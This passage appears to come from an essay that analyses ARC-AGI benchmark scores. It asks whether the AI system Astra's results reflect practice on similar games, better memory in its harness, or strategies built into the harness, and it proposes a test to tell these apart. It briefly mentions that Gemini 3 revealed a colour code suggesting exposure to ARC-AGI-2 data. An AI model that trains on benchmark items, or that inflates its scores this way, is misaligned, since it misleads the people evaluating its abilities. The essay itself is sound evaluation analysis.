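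Astra's play does not settle the question either. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. It also kept compact notes on each game's objects and rules, so it was evidently tracking how the game worked. But a model that had practised on thousands of similar games might play just as efficiently and write the same kind of notes. ARC Prize describes nothing comparable to the colour code that Gemini 3 revealed on ARC-AGI-2, but this is only weak evidence that Astra had not practised.

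Memory is a more ordinary explanation for the gap between the harnesses. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game again after every move because the standard harness discarded its earlier reasoning. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in this explanation, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra also support it. Better memory gives a model no information about the rules of a game, so the higher score isn't a sign of cheating. The lower score may understate what the model can do.

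A harness can also contain a strategy for particular games, in which case the score partly reflects its designers' work. Before release, the ARC Prize Foundation had researchers build harnesses using three public games and tested them on the rest. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. The foundation concludes that success with such harnesses does not carry over to unseen games. But neither game was among the original three, so the harness did carry over in one case.

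To find out how much practice contributes to Astra's score, the foundation could build two groups of new games that people find equally difficult. One group would combine common rules from existing games in new ways, and the other would use rules with no close precedent. If Astra used the same harness for both groups and did well on the first but much worse on the second, its score would depend heavily on familiar rules.
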